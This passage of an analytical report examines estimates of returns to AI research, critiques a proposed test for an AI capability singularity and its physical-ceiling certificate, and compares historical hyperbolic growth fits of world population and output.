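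Several of these steps are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0 and 2.5 would give 1.5. The published range of 0.4 to 3.6 is also a judgement, extending a factor of three in either direction from the central estimate. They treated equal ratios within the range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the distribution above 1 and explains their estimate that progress would "probably (~60%)" accelerate. An earlier article, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), had put r between 1 and 4.

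### Reworking 0.92 divided by 0.86

Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by research growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07. The 0.92 averages four rates: the 0.99 from Ho's team, the 0.09 for gains that don't depend on scale, 0.92 for computer vision and, with half the weight, 1.17 for the part of the fall in the price of running open models that better hardware doesn't explain. The 0.86 averages two estimates of staff growth, 0.85 for OpenAI and 0.88 for AI laboratories generally.

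Changing one choice at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Change to the calculation | Efficiency growth | Effort growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Leave out the 0.09 estimate | 1.08 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Use only the price of running models | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Use only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Use Ho's guess of tenfold growth a year | 2.30 | 0.86 | 2.68 |
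| Count experimental compute as effort | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Count research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The last row would be correct if most useful ideas came from outside the leading laboratories. The periods don't match either. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, the staff data start in late 2022, and much of the other evidence on efficiency comes from the decade before. If staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing that earlier efficiency growth by recent staff growth makes r too low.

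The next table sets the published central estimates side by side, along with the 0.96 worked out from Ho and Whitfill's inputs.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | not given here |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
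| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| Forethought | AI software | Researchers, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI software | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Several of the estimates share data on computer vision or on the efficiency of language-model training, so the clustering of all seven around 1 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

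### Tadepalli's two conditions

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI can do all the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that. It splits research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only humans can, and progress depends on all of them. If AI gets more efficient but takes on few new tasks, the human tasks slow the research down. If AI takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the same amount of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips is spread over more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the efficiency returns (the 1.07 above) and the capability returns to each exceed 1. The capability returns measure how quickly the human tasks become less of a constraint as research effort grows.

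Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. About 46% of that growth, or 0.89 log points a year, came from software. Multiplying this by 1.31, which describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks, gives 1.16 log points a year as the rate at which the human-only share of the work shrinks.

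The remaining parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. It is 0 if research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, and above 1 if they replace each other easily. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from the GATE model because nobody has estimated it for research tasks. The shrinkage has to exceed (1 − σ) times the growth of effort, or 0.39 × 0.86 = 0.34. Dividing 1.16 by 0.34 gives about 3.4. With less rounding, the paper's figure is 3.45.

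The capability condition therefore seems to be met comfortably, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers that figure to 0.52 and lowers the capability returns to 1.4. If research also needed its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the capability returns would fall to about 0.5.

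Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random sets of inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37% of draws, only the capability condition in 7%, and both in 7%. The 49% depends on the input ranges, which were chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could be the tightest limit.

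### Fifteen percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question, whether AI that only assists human researchers already helps enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per log point of efficiency) > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. The calculation uses 1 for r, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, and 6.5 for the last factor. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

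To see how close recent progress has come, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then 0.56, and the Jones law gives p = 1 − β + 0.56λ. With r = 1, λ equals β, so p = 1 − 0.44β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find.

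The threshold depends on uncertain estimates. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of older models. The tripling of effort combines staff growth with Epoch AI's 3.3-fold estimate for chips, which covers all buyers and includes the boom of 2023. The effort figure also leaves out inference, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If such inference averaged 5% of research spending over those six months, it would add at least 0.46 log points a year to the growth of effort.

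The factor of 6.5 index points per log point of compute matters even more. Comparisons within model families suggest it is about 4, which would raise the threshold to 25%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% observed. But growth that fast is implausible alongside a factor of 6.5, because efficiency alone would then add 15 index points a year. That is nearly the whole gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, so almost none of the gain would be attributable to growth in compute.

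The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. And the gain is in staff productivity, which is only one part of research effort. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is only 3% per index point.

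Code output is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) points out that the value of the extra code depends on how important code is compared with thinking, writing and running experiments, and on whether more code makes those activities more or less valuable. In the simplest model, productivity has a constant elasticity with respect to code, so eight times the code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive if that elasticity is one-half, and 1.7 times if it is one-quarter.

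An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first 10 index points, and 4 times as productive as at the start by the end of the last 6. The average gain is still 9% per point, but the gain over the last 6 points is 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

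They also suggest estimating the response without surveys. Past trade-offs between training and inference suggest that one index point is worth as much as 15 to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the rise in effort. With r at 1, reaching the threshold would require a share above one-half even at 30%, and no possible share would be enough at 15%.

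### Whether labour can replace compute

These calculations don't show how much research AI labour could do if compute for experiments stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find this out from the past choices of four laboratories. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory shifts towards compute, and the shift is larger if compute can easily replace staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in compute per employee for each one percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

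Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute, with a separate constant for each laboratory. This gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour are highly substitutable. As compute became much cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

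The second specification assumes that researchers have to test new methods at close to the scale of the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. When Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labour is useless without more large experiments. The price of these experiments had risen faster than wages, yet laboratories had spent a growing share of their money on them.

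| Sample or method | Observations | σ, raw compute (standard error) | σ, large experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
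| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row uses local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in pay that did not come from the laboratories' own research. The first specification is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. With different compute prices, σ falls below 1, so labour and compute become complements. From 2020 on, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

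The data are also thin. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest series is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not observe. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with final training runs taking only 10% of research and development compute and experiments taking the rest.

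An error in the assumed ratio would change σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The second specification is especially sensitive to such a change. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments at every laboratory, so the regression can't measure how laboratories adjusted that number. It also puts nearly the same compute series on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

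Taken literally, the second result also fits poorly with the efficiency data. If the number of large experiments never changed and labour couldn't replace them, research effort barely grew. Under the Jones law, efficiency growth should have slowed for any β above 0, but Ho and colleagues found no slowdown between 2012 and 2023. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that larger training runs may have produced much of the efficiency growth. If they didn't, either the number of experiments rose or labour did replace some of them.

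### When r above 1 is enough

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the compute for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for explosive growth in efficiency, which in the notation used here are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, r × (1 − compute's weight in research) must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises.

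In the first case, AI labour can eventually do without more experiments. In the last case, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, so no positive β allows an explosion, even if r is 5. With a negative β, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In the middle case, where compute's weight is two-thirds, r has to exceed 3, and no central estimate for AI in the table does. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which lowers 1.89 to 0.63 and 1.26 to 0.42. Forethought's 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed compute, so dividing it by three would count that effect twice. But that reduction was only a quarter, from 4 to 3. Replacing it with a two-thirds reduction, and leaving the other steps alone, would lower the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5.

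Forethought defends the smaller discount by arguing that growing compute never increased the number of near-frontier experiments, because frontier models grew too. If so, past software progress depended less on extra compute than the spending shares imply. AI researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests and so run more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second specification holds that predictive ability constant.

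Even with σ below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the ceiling. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour start with equal weight, the ceiling on research effort is 32 times today's level at σ = 0.83 but only twice today's at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0 extra labour adds nothing.

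## Adding up resource exponents and physical ceilings

The returns to research describe a feedback loop through algorithms. Capability can also feed back through money, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, data and power. Jafari and colleagues add these channels into a single growth exponent and pair it with a test of physical limits. They give no numerical values for the exponents.

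### Splitting the exponent into channels

In the notation used here, their model is

dI/dt = k I^(p₀) A^(a_A) C^(a_C) D^(a_D) E^(a_E)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, D is data and E is energy. Each resource exponent gives the percentage rise in the speed of improvement from one percent more of that resource. If a_C is 0.3, doubling compute makes improvement 23% faster. The exponent p₀ is capability's own feedback, which is how speed responds to capability when efficiency and the resources stay fixed.

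In practice they don't stay fixed. Let u_C be the percentage rise in compute that accompanies a one percent rise in capability, and define u_A, u_D and u_E in the same way. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to log I gives

p = p₀ + a_A u_A + a_C u_C + a_D u_D + a_E u_E

If the first two terms alone add up to more than 1, the model reaches a singularity even with fixed resources.

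Along a recorded path, u_C is the growth rate of compute divided by the growth rate of capability, g_C/g_I. If a_C is 0.3 and compute grows twice as fast as capability, compute adds 0.6 to p. It adds the same 0.6 even if investors bought the chips for reasons unrelated to what AI had achieved, so the sum measures feedback only if capability caused the growth in resources.

### Bounds from chip, power and data series

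Jafari and colleagues then measure resources against capital, K, which is the money available for building. They write v_C for the percentage rise in compute per one percent rise in capital, and bound it and its counterparts with recorded growth rates:

v_C ≤ g_fab/g_K, v_E ≤ g_power/g_K, v_D ≤ g_data/g_K

Here g_fab is the growth rate of fabrication capacity. They also argue that no resource can outgrow capital in the long run, so none of the three ratios can exceed 1. Putting the ratios into the earlier sum gives their estimate:

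p_tot = p₀ + a_A u_A + a_C v_C + a_D v_D + a_E v_E

The decision rule rejects p ≤ 1 at the 5% level when p_tot − 1.645s is above 1, where s is the standard error of p_tot. Jafari and colleagues treat a rejection as evidence for a singularity if no physical ceiling is holding progress back. If the test does not reject and the speed of improvement stays under a suitable ceiling, they say this "certifies nonsingularity".

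### A worked example

For investment, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent on property and equipment from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Spending grew about 70% a year, or 0.53 log points, and its growth has not slowed since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted more than $210 billion for four of the five companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

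According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.92 log points a year. Operations per watt rose by 0.40 log points in the year to September 2025, so the power those chips need has grown by roughly 0.52 log points a year. For data, the example uses the growth in tokens per training run from GPT-3 to Qwen3, which is 0.96 log points a year. It uses METR's time horizon to measure capability.

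Every number in the fourth column is an assumption, because nobody has measured these exponents.

| Channel | Growth (log points a year) | Growth relative to capital | Exponent (assumed) | Contribution, with ratios capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability's own feedback | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Algorithms (a_A u_A) | – | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Compute | 0.92 | 1.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Data | 0.96 | 1.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
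| Energy | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 1.10 |

The total is above 1, but lowering each of the five assumed numbers by 0.05 would reduce it to 0.85. The total also depends on which data series is used. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from all data centres rose 17% that year. Using that rate would cut energy's growth relative to capital from 0.98 to 0.30.

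### Cheaper computing breaks the bound of 1

Compute and data both outgrew capital in this example, which the bound of 1 says can't last. The argument for the bound starts from an equation in which each unit of capital adds a fixed amount of compute per year. Under that assumption compute can't outgrow capital for long. But chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. If compute per dollar grows by h log points a year, then

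v_C = 1 + h/g_K

which is above 1 for as long as prices keep falling. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware costs only doubled, as Epoch AI summarised it. That makes v_C about 1.3. The 1.74 in the table is less exact, since the five companies also spend on warehouses and ordinary servers, but it lies on the same side of 1. Removing the cap raises the total in the example from 1.10 to 1.48.

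Jafari and colleagues allow for better chips in a later inequality, which replaces g_fab with the growth in available accelerators plus the growth in tokens processed per joule. But growth in the number of chips should be added to growth in speed per chip, while growth in operations per joule should be added to growth in power. In the year to September 2025, the number of AI chips sold per quarter grew by 0.30 log points and their operations per joule by 0.40. If tokens per joule rose at the same rate as operations per joule, the inequality would limit compute growth to 0.70, but the computing power of those chips grew by 1.09.

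Even a correct bound of this kind applies only to the world total, since a single laboratory can raise its share.

The bound on data is wrong in the opposite direction. Jafari and colleagues add the growth rates of human text, synthetic text and the replacement coefficient. If synthetic text doubles from 10 to 20 trillion tokens while human text of equal value stays at 20 trillion, the whole dataset grows by 0.29 log points, but the bound allows 0.69.

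### Capital in place of capability

The larger problem is the switch from u to v. The formula for p requires growth relative to capability, and the two ratios are linked by

u_C = v_C × g_K/g_I

p_tot omits the factor g_K/g_I, which changes the total unless capital and capability grow at the same rate. METR's time horizon has grown by about 1.93 log points a year since 2023, so the factor in the worked example is 0.53/1.93, or 0.27. Multiplying the three uncapped resource terms by 0.27 lowers the total from 1.48, well above the threshold, to 0.77, well below it.

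On a scale where capability grows more slowly than capital, the omission makes p too small. Suppose progress comes entirely from larger training runs, with no feedback, and capability is the inverse of the loss above the floor. In the C4 scaling law, ten times the compute removes a third of that loss, so capability rises as C^0.176. If compute grows exponentially at 0.92 a year, capability grows exponentially at 0.16 a year and p is exactly 1. The formula with v_C instead gives 0.176 × 1.74, or 0.31. Capital grew 3.3 times as fast as capability, and multiplying 0.31 by 3.3 gives the correct value.

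Dividing by g_K also means that if investment growth suddenly halved while chips already on order kept arriving, v_C would double and p_tot would rise. An analyst would then record stronger feedback even though investment growth had slowed.

The same confusion leads to a false result in one of the paper's case studies. Jafari and colleagues consider capital that reaches infinity at a date T, with compute keeping pace, and conclude that capability stays finite as long as p₀ + a_A u_A is at most 1. In the simplest case, that sum is 0 and speed is the square root of compute. If capital and compute both equal 1/(T − t)², speed is 1/(T − t), so capability grows as −log(T − t), which is infinite at T. The exponent relative to capital is only 0.5 throughout, but p, the slope of log speed on log capability, rises without limit.

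### Energy counted twice

Energy contributes to AI progress mainly by running chips. Once a model includes all the compute, extra energy adds almost nothing, so a_E should be close to zero.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year. With a_C at 0.3, compute growth raises the speed of improvement by 0.42 log points a year. Giving energy an exponent of 0.3 as well would add another 0.33, but almost all of that would count the compute growth twice.

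Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that power limits compute but keep both terms in the sum. They propose estimating a_C from changes in compute while energy, data and capability stay constant. With energy constant, compute can grow only through more efficient chips or better utilisation, so little of the record would be usable. The energy series may also contain no separate information. Epoch AI estimated from chip counts that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, so a regression on compute and that series would use two variables derived from the same kind of data.

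Dropping energy from the worked example lowers the total from 0.77 to 0.74. That total can be checked against METR's time horizon. If the horizon has doubled at a steady pace since 2023, its growth is exponential and p is 1 on that scale. The assumed exponents are then too small by 0.26 in total, but the time-horizon data don't show which of them to raise.

### Exponents taken from loss curves

To avoid guessing a_C, Jafari and colleagues cap it with the slope of log loss on log compute. In the C4 example, that slope is 0.011 for the first tenfold increase above Gopher's budget. With a_C at that cap, compute would contribute about 0.02 to p_tot. Subtracting the loss floor first gives a slope of 0.176, sixteen times as large. The paper doesn't specify which loss to use, though its capability scale divides each loss by its floor instead of subtracting the floor, which would give 0.011. The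 slope also describes how good a model is at a given budget, whereas a_C describes how fast models improve. They are equal only in special cases, such as the scaling-law example with steady compute growth.

For data, they use a result from learning theory that on some classes of problem, no method can reduce error faster than N^(−w), where N is the number of examples. They subtract w from the data exponent. This seems backwards, because a larger w allows faster learning but lowers the cap on the exponent.

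### Noisy data make the certificate easier to get

The decision rule tests the hypothesis that p is at most 1, but failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. In the worked example, suppose each of the five assumed numbers has an independent standard error of 0.1. The standard error of the total is then 0.22, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is 1.10 − 1.645 × 0.22 = 0.74. Because this bound is below 1, the test doesn't reject the hypothesis. If growth also passed the ceiling test, it would qualify for a certificate of safety even though the central estimate of p is above 1.

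An estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.4 would also qualify for the certificate. If better measurements cut the standard error to 0.1 and left the estimate at 1.5, it would no longer qualify. Collecting fewer data therefore makes the certificate easier to obtain. A sound rule would require the upper confidence limit, p_tot + 1.645s, to be below 1. With a standard error of 0.22, the estimate would have to be below 0.64. One passage in the paper gives the condition as an estimate of at most 1 "with a one-sided band", which could mean this stricter rule, but the formal test and the paper's other statements of it rely on failure to reject.

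Rejections are unreliable for a different reason, which is that Jafari and colleagues build p_tot partly from upper bounds on resource growth. If a sum of upper bounds is below 1, the true value must also be below 1, but a sum of 1.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.5. Even a precise total above 1 therefore wouldn't establish that p exceeds 1.

### The lowest ceiling binds

The second half of the method asks how fast improvement could go in a given set of buildings. Jafari and colleagues write

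dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × S

where Φ(I) is the factor for capability's own feedback, roughly I^(p₀), and S is the service rate, an upper limit on useful information processing:

S = c × min(P/(k_B T ln 2), B_mem, B_io)

P is usable power and T is absolute temperature. The other two limits, both in bits per second, are memory bandwidth and input-output bandwidth, the rate at which data can enter and leave the machines. The constant c is the most capability the system can gain per bit processed. As with the inputs to chip production, the lowest limit determines the ceiling.

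Usable power is less than metered power because it leaves out cooling, losses in converting the grid's supply, and leakage through transistors that aren't switching.

Jafari and colleagues also infer from the three limits that compute can't rise faster, relative to capital, than the slowest of power, memory bandwidth and input-output bandwidth. Epoch AI's data on the largest sites contradict this for power. Compute at those sites grew faster than power because operations per joule rose, and the limit would hold only after that improvement had stopped.

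### The Landauer limit for one gigawatt

The power term comes from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, that is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. One gigawatt can therefore support at most

10^9 / (2.87 × 10^−21) = 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second.

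An H100 with its share of the other computing equipment needs 1,453 watts, so a gigawatt of IT power runs about 688,000 of them. Epoch AI once listed Amazon's New Carlisle site at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, which is 7% fewer per gigawatt. At peak speed, the 688,000 H100s perform 1.36 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. Each operation uses as much energy as erasing 260 million bits at the Landauer limit.

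That overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) assumed pessimistically that every transistor in a processor discards a bit in every clock cycle, and found that the processor of the day was only three orders of magnitude above the limit. Under the same assumption, the H100's 80 billion transistors, switching 1.83 billion times a second, would need at least 0.42 watts. The chip is rated at 700 watts, about 1,700 times as much. So the gap is between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold, depending on what counts as an erasure.

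Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more practical limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current chips. Storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and they assumed that even a very lean chip has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and the wires' capacitance per centimetre has not fallen much in one or two decades. Taking all of this into account, their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors.

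If efficiency keeps rising by 0.40 log points a year, a 200-fold gain takes 13 years. It takes 21 years at the slower long-run pace Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, a doubling every 2.7 years. The practical limit and the Landauer limit both apply to ordinary irreversible logic. A reversible computer, whose inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs, could in principle avoid the Landauer limit, but nobody builds AI chips that way.

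The Landauer term can't be the binding one in the formula for S. All the AI chips shipped so far have a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second (5.6 × 10^20 bits per second), some 600 million times below the Landauer limit for a single gigawatt. Since the formula multiplies all three terms by the same c, memory or input-output bandwidth will always be the smallest. Power limits real data centers by limiting how many chips they can run, and that ceiling is far lower than the one from Landauer's principle.

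### Why a power cap is not enough

Suppose a government fixes the power of every data center forever, so that S never rises above some constant. The speed of improvement can still reach S × I^(p₀). If p₀ is 1, capability grows at most exponentially. If p₀ is 1.2 and growth starts at 1 log point a year, the ceiling on capability goes to infinity after five years, even though power stays fixed.

The theorem by Jafari and colleagues correctly states that a bounded service rate excludes a singularity only if the integral of 1/Φ(I) up to infinity is infinite. If Φ is a power of I, this means the exponent p₀ must be at most 1. But a large part of the method's purpose was to find out whether p₀, which measures capability's own feedback, exceeds 1. An analyst who already knew that p₀ was at most 1 would need the power data only to rule out the resource channels.

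A ceiling with constant c also assumes, in effect, that there is no feedback through algorithms. Better algorithms get more capability out of each bit processed, so c rises as they improve. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a constant c. If c rises as I^0.4 and p₀ is 0.8, the ceiling rises as I^1.2 and no longer excludes a singularity.

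Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating Φ from the record, by dividing each observed speed by the service rate at that date and fitting a curve against capability. They then check that observed speeds stay below the fitted ceiling. A curve through the middle of the points will have about half of them above it, and one raised to cover all the points will pass by construction, so neither outcome is a test of the theory. The integral also runs to infinite capability, and any fitted curve covers only the levels already reached. (The final decision rule contains a misprint too. It divides Φ by S instead of multiplying, so that cutting a site's power would raise its ceiling. Elsewhere the paper labels the same quotient a typographical error.)

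By the laws of physics, a site with finite power can perform only finitely many operations a second. Anything proportional to operations, such as the number of AI researchers running at once with a given program, is therefore finite. But capability need not be proportional to operations. A model's time horizon, for example, can go to infinity just because the model stops making mistakes.

### What resource growth can bound

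With growth measured relative to capability, the compute channel contributes a_C × g_C/g_I to p. On METR's time horizon, using recent chip sales, that is 0.48 × a_C. If doubling compute at most doubles the speed of improvement, a_C is at most 1 and compute adds at most 0.48. A reliable measurement of p = 1.6 on that scale would then mean that at least 1.12 came from other channels. If data growth contributed less than 0.12 of this, the remainder would exceed 1, which is enough for a singularity in the model even with a fixed stock of chips. This bound requires an upper limit on a_C, but no estimate of p₀ or assumption about algorithms.

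Resource records can also explain a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing only 23% a year while their capital spending was growing 70%, and that on those trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to fund further increases from savings, borrowing or new shares. Suppose spending growth fell to the growth rate of cash flow, 0.21 log points a year, while compute per dollar kept improving by 0.39, the difference between the growth rates of chip sales and spending in the worked example. Compute would then grow by 0.60 log points a year, or 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

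With a_C at 0.3, that would reduce the growth in the speed of improvement by about 0.10 log points a year. If the time horizon had been growing exponentially at 1.93 a year, its measured exponent would drop from 1 to about 0.95, even though AI's contribution to research had not changed.

Supply delays can also cause such a drop. Fitzgerald reported that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". A formula that treats spending as the driver of compute would reverse cause and effect here, since the late deliveries reduced recorded spending.

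## Testing directly whether growth speeds up with its level

An analyst with a dated record of capability can estimate the exponent directly, without using the separate channels, by regressing the logarithm of the speed of improvement on the logarithm of the capability level in a moving window.

### From raw readings to a slope and its error

Suppose a capability measure with a natural zero reads 1, 2, 4.2, 9.3 and 19.8 at yearly intervals. For each interval, the analyst divides the difference in natural logarithms by the elapsed time to get the growth rate. The midpoint level is the geometric mean of the two readings, and multiplying it by the growth rate gives the speed.

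| Interval | Growth rate (log points a year) | Level halfway up | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.693 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Year 2 | 0.742 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
| Year 3 | 0.795 | 6.25 | 4.97 |
| Year 4 | 0.756 | 13.57 | 10.25 |

With x for the logarithm of the level and y for the logarithm of the speed, the slope of the best-fitting line is

p̂ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

and its standard error is

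se = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s² is the sum of squared vertical distances from the line, divided by the number of intervals minus two. Here the slope is 1.04 and the standard error 0.03. With only four intervals, a one-sided test at the 5% level subtracts 2.92 standard errors instead of the usual 1.645, so the lower bound is 0.96 and the test does not reject p ≤ 1. If the last reading had been 22 instead of 19.8, the slope would have been 1.09 with a standard error of 0.001, and the test would have rejected easily.

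Moving the window forward by one interval then gives another slope. Jafari and colleagues recommend these rolling slopes because p may change as capability rises. A short window detects such changes quickly, but each slope then depends on very few points. Neighbouring intervals also share a reading, so an error in the shared reading that raises one speed lowers the next. The textbook standard error does not account for this. An interval in which the record did not change has a speed of zero, which has no logarithm. Deleting those intervals makes progress look faster than it was, so it is better to merge each one with the next interval.

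### World population up to 1960 and after

Demographers and economists used this kind of evidence long before anyone applied it to AI. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Differentiating this gives a speed proportional to N^2.01, so p is almost exactly 2. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

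| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth from the formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

Thirty years after publication, the formula was still within 6% of the actual population. But the actual growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and by 1990 the formula's growth rate was more than 50% higher than the real one. This is a good reason to test growth speeds rather than how closely a curve fits the levels.

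Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, extended the record back to one million BCE and argued that growth should rise with population because more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Kremer regressed the growth rate on population and found about half a percentage point more growth a year for each extra billion people. A growth rate roughly proportional to population again means p is about 2.

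Kremer also had evidence about cause, which a regression on one series can't provide. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans arrived. The regions' levels of technology did broadly follow their size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out.

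### World output and the quality of old data

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. In his model, a plague or a good century changes the level from which later growth starts, so the model produces a range of possible paths. Earlier fits treated each departure from the curve as noise with no effect on later growth. Roodman estimated an exponent of about 1.5, and the median path reached infinity in 2047.

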